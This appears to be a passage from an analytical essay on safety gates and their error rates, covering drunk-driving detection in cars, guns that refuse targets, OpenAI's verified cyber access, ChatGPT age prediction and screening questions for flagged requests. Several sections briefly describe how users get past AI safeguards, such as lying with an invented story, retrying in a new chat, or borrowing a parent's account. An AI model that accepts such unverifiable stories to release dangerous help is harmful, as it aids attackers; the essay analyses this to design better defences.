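The rule was due in November 2024, but the law allows an extension of up to three years. NHTSA's February report to Congress, *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026), gave no date for it. In October, Fix (2026) wrote in *KILL-SWITCH UPDATE*, a column critical of the plan, that the agency had not formally proposed a rule. The plan does have support in Congress, where the House voted 268 to 164 against an amendment to block its funding, according to CBT News' *House rejects GOP bid to block anti-drunken driving technology in new vehicles*.

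False alarms are one of the main obstacles, because Americans make about 227 billion car trips a year. NHTSA warns that even a system with 99.9% accuracy could make "millions to tens of millions" of errors a year, counting both sober drivers it stops and drunk drivers it misses. That estimate seems low, since one error in every 1,000 trips would be 227 million a year. The agency doesn't explain its range, though it would fit a period when only a small share of cars had the system.

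The report also cites an estimate of 127 million episodes of alcohol-impaired driving in 2020. If that is still about right, roughly one trip in 1,800 involves a drunk driver. The table assumes that every car has the system and that it is equally accurate with drunk and sober drivers.

| Accuracy | Sober drivers stopped per day | Drunk trips missed per year | Share of stops that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
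| 99% | 6.2 million | 1.3 million | 5% |
| 99.9% | 622,000 | 127,000 | 36% |
| 99.99% | 62,000 | 12,700 | 85% |

At 99.9% accuracy, a sober person who drives three times a day would be wrongly blocked from driving about once a year, if the errors were spread evenly across drivers. But they might fall repeatedly on the same people, such as those whose eyes or faces the camera reads badly.

These results are much better than those for a gate that looks for mass shooters, because drunk driving is far more common. But the agency knows of no technology that is even claimed to come close to 99.9%. It calls the current error rate near the legal limit unacceptably high but gives no figure. It also says that no car in production can passively detect whether a driver is at or above 0.08.

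Some manufacturers are working on breath and touch sensors that measure alcohol. Others want to infer impairment from the driver's eyes, face and steering, which is closer to what airport officers did when they looked for signs of fear. But a tired driver may drift out of the lane just as a drunk driver does. When NHTSA began work on the rule in January 2024, it listed several unsolved problems, including how to distinguish between alcohol impairment, drowsiness and distraction.

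Alcohol detection is easier to test than intent detection, because testers can produce alcohol on demand and nobody can build a device that simulates malice. The agency has built a prototype device that simulates a drunk person's breath. Once such a device works reliably, testers can present a car with a known alcohol concentration thousands of times and count the errors.

The right response still depends on when the car detects the alcohol. If the car hasn't moved yet, preventing it from starting is probably effective, but if it is already on a motorway, stopping in the lane could cause a crash.

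### Guns that refuse certain targets

Zaid Al-Ali applies a similar idea to guns in *Should Guns Be Able to Say No?* (Verfassungsblog, 2026). Some military and precision rifles already have sights that recognise and track a target. Al-Ali would use the same technology to stop a gun from firing at "blatantly illegal targets", and hopes this could prevent school shootings and massacres of civilians in war. His "limited-target firearm" would only have to identify what it is pointed at, whereas Bringsjord and colleagues' gun has to determine what the person holding it intends.

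This works if the target's appearance settles whether shooting is lawful. A small child's appearance nearly always does, but an adult's usually doesn't, because the law depends on what that adult is doing. A camera on the El Paso gunman's rifle would have shown adults in a car park, and so might a camera on the gun of someone defending himself there. To protect adults, the gun would have to determine whether the target is attacking anyone, which means guessing the target's intent instead of the shooter's. Even a rule about minors has exceptions. The attacker at Antioch High School was 17, so a police gun designed not to fire at teenagers could have locked when an officer aimed it at him.

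Al-Ali acknowledges that the gun may misidentify people because of their height or posture, poor light, or an obstructed view. He replies that society already tolerates errors by machines, such as self-driving cars, when the benefits outweigh them, and that the question is whether the gun would reduce harm overall. That is the right question, but he gives no error rates to answer it. The person defending himself may die if the gun misidentifies a short attacker as a child and doesn't fire, and the gun will fire at a tall child if it misidentifies the child as an adult.

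His main precedent is automatic emergency braking, in which a car brakes by itself when a crash is imminent and the driver hasn't reacted. It supports the principle that the law may let a machine override a person, but it is weaker evidence that the gun would work. The car has to measure distance and speed, and almost no driver wants to hit anything, so the system's purpose matches the driver's. An attacker wants the gun's safety system to fail and can cover its camera. Mistakes also have different consequences, since unnecessary braking is usually over in a moment (though it can cause a collision from behind), whereas a locked gun may leave someone defenceless.

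Automatic emergency braking is also less settled than the comparison implies. The US requirement is not yet in force. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the road safety agency proposed moving the deadline from September 2029 to September 2031. The agency's administrator said that the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". A safety group called the delay unnecessary.

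Another objection is that attackers would use a different gun. Al-Ali answers that a measure can save lives without stopping everyone, and that many crimes are impulsive, so even a small obstacle prevents some of them. He gives the example of a soldier who panics and tries to fire at a shadow. If the rifle locks because the shadow is a child, the soldier is very unlikely to draw a pistol and shoot the child deliberately. The argument is convincing for panic and carelessness, but much less so for a school shooting planned for months. Al-Ali would eventually require the technology only in newly made guns, so a patient attacker could look for an old one.

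### Verified access for security researchers

An AI company can also check who is asking. Instructions for breaking into a computer system are useful to both its defenders and criminals, so the purpose of a request is often unclear from its text. OpenAI therefore gives approved users access to cybersecurity capabilities that it restricts for ordinary accounts. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reports that the programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, began in February 2026 with automated identity checks and later added tiers for people who prove more about their work. It is now called Daybreak Access, with tiers named Blue and Red, according to OpenAI's *Trusted access for cyber common issues and troubleshooting*.

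Individual applicants must show a government ID. Since 1 September 2026, they must also log in with a hardware-backed passkey, a credential tied to a physical device, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Those who don't can still use ChatGPT with standard access. The passkey makes it harder for a criminal to get in with a researcher's stolen password.

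None of this reveals what the researcher will do with the model. A security professional who has decided to rob his employer passes every check, as does the owner of a fingerprint-locked gun. Verification probably does lower the share of users who are criminals, since few criminals are willing to submit their own passport, and it gives investigators a name if something goes wrong. But it also turns away some harmless people, such as a student who finds bugs as a hobby and can't show a professional need.

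A false negative here is an approved user who misuses the model, and a false positive is a genuine defender whom OpenAI refuses. OpenAI would have to detect misuse to measure its false negatives, but the misuse may look exactly like the work it approved. Measuring false positives would require following up with the people it rejected.

### Predicting a user's age

Age is easier to verify than purpose because almost everyone has a document showing their date of birth. But most people don't want to show a passport to use a chatbot, so ChatGPT first estimates their age. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* explains that the system considers signals such as the general topics a user discusses, the times of day they use ChatGPT and how long the account has existed. If the system predicts that the user may be under 18, ChatGPT moves the account to a version for teenagers, which may reduce sensitive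 content such as graphic violence and sexual or violent role-play. This can happen even if the user gave an adult's date of birth when signing up.

An adult who disagrees can appeal through Persona, an outside company, with a live selfie, a government ID or both, depending on the country. Persona deletes the images within seven days and tells OpenAI only the date of birth or an estimated age. If Persona confirms that the user is an adult, OpenAI removes the limits and stops predicting that user's age. The account stays active throughout, so an adult restricted by mistake loses only some features until they spend a few minutes verifying their age.

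In its explanation, OpenAI concedes that the prediction is "not perfect" but gives no error rate. Keegan, in *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that the system classified minors as adults 12% of the time, which would make its sensitivity to minors 88%. There are complaints about the opposite error, classifying adults as minors, but no rate. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults stuck in the teenage version who worry that getting out would compromise their privacy.

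The appeal can correct only one of these errors, the flagging of adults as minors. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 users are minors, and that the system misses 12% of the minors and wrongly flags 5% of the adults (all these numbers except the 12% are invented). It flags 88 minors and 45 adults, so about two-thirds of its flags are correct. If 36 of the 45 adults prove their age, 9 remain in the wrong version. But the 12 minors it missed have no reason to appeal. An evaluator who looked only at appeals would therefore see only the errors affecting adults, and might loosen a threshold that already let too many minors through. Bail and loan records have the opposite bias, because they show the harm done by people whom the gate let through.

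A teenager can also avoid the prediction altogether by borrowing a parent's account.

### What a question is worth

A gate that can't verify anything can still include a question for the user. A question inconveniences a harmless user only a little, so by the cost rule it is justified at a much lower probability of harm than a refusal is. The answer is useful as evidence only if harmful and harmless people tend to answer differently.

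Suppose that a filter has flagged 10,010 requests for technical help with fireworks, 10 of them from people who want to hurt someone. The assistant asks each user what the display is for and what permission they have. It helps those who give a convincing answer and sends the rest to a human reviewer. Say that 90% of the harmless users answer convincingly, because they have a real event to describe. Everything then depends on how well the malicious users lie. (All these numbers are invented.)

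| Malicious users who answer convincingly | Malicious users sent to review | Harmless users sent to review | Probability of malice after a convincing answer | Probability of malice after an unconvincing one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 1,000 | 0.01% | 0.9% |
| 50% | 5 | 1,000 | 0.06% | 0.5% |
| 90% | 1 | 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

In the top row, the question cuts the reviewer's work by nine-tenths and misses only one malicious user. In the bottom row, the likelihood ratio of any answer is 1, so the probability of malice stays at 0.1%. The reviewer's work still falls by nine-tenths, but nine malicious users get help, and picking a tenth of the requests at random would have done equally well.

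A designer should expect the bottom row when users lose nothing by lying. Game theorists call a statement cheap talk if making it carries no penalty and nobody can check it. A malicious user can type that he is organising a village fair, and if that fails he can open a new chat and try a school project. Results can be even worse than the bottom row, because somebody who has prepared a story may answer better than an honest person who is in a hurry or resents the question. If 99% of malicious users were convincing, a poor answer would be slight evidence of innocence.

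The remedy is to make lying harder or riskier. The assistant could ask for a permit number and check it, since an honest pyrotechnician can supply one and most bombers can't. A company can also attach consequences to the answer. Organisations that apply for OpenAI's cybersecurity programme must describe how they plan to use it, and their answers and attestations become part of the contract. A false answer could therefore have worse consequences for them than a rejected application. This deters a company with a reputation and money to lose more than it deters a thief using a forged passport.

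Asking someone a question can also be worthwhile when the answer doesn't change the probability of malice, because it may change what help they need. If someone who asks how burglars defeat a lock says he is choosing a new one, the assistant can help him choose, which is a safer task whether or not he is telling the truth.

### Delays, partial answers and review

If the answer leaves doubt, the gate can delay the action. Delaying a drunk driver removes the danger because the alcohol wears off. An impulse to hurt someone may also pass, which is Al-Ali's argument for obstacles, but someone with a careful plan may be willing to wait longer than a harmless user would tolerate. The harm caused by a delay also varies. A researcher who has to wait a day for a hacking tool is usually only annoyed, but the delay could be serious if the researcher needs the tool that afternoon to help stop an attack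 on a hospital's computers.

A partial answer, as in safe completion, avoids the wait and gives every user the same limited help. Similarly, the law on impaired driving allows a car to limit driving instead of preventing it. ChatGPT's version for teenagers is another example.

Human review should usually come after these steps because it takes the most time. The reviewer can then look for new evidence, for example by phoning the site of the fireworks display. But if a convincing story is enough to unlock the full answer before review, the best liars will never reach a reviewer. It is safer to let an explanation nobody can check unlock, at most, a more relevant partial answer without the dangerous details.

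All these steps take time, and some gates have to act immediately. An assistant can wait for a permit number, but once somebody has raised a gun, there is no time to question its owner or consult a reviewer. The gun's designer has to choose in advance between letting it fire and locking it.
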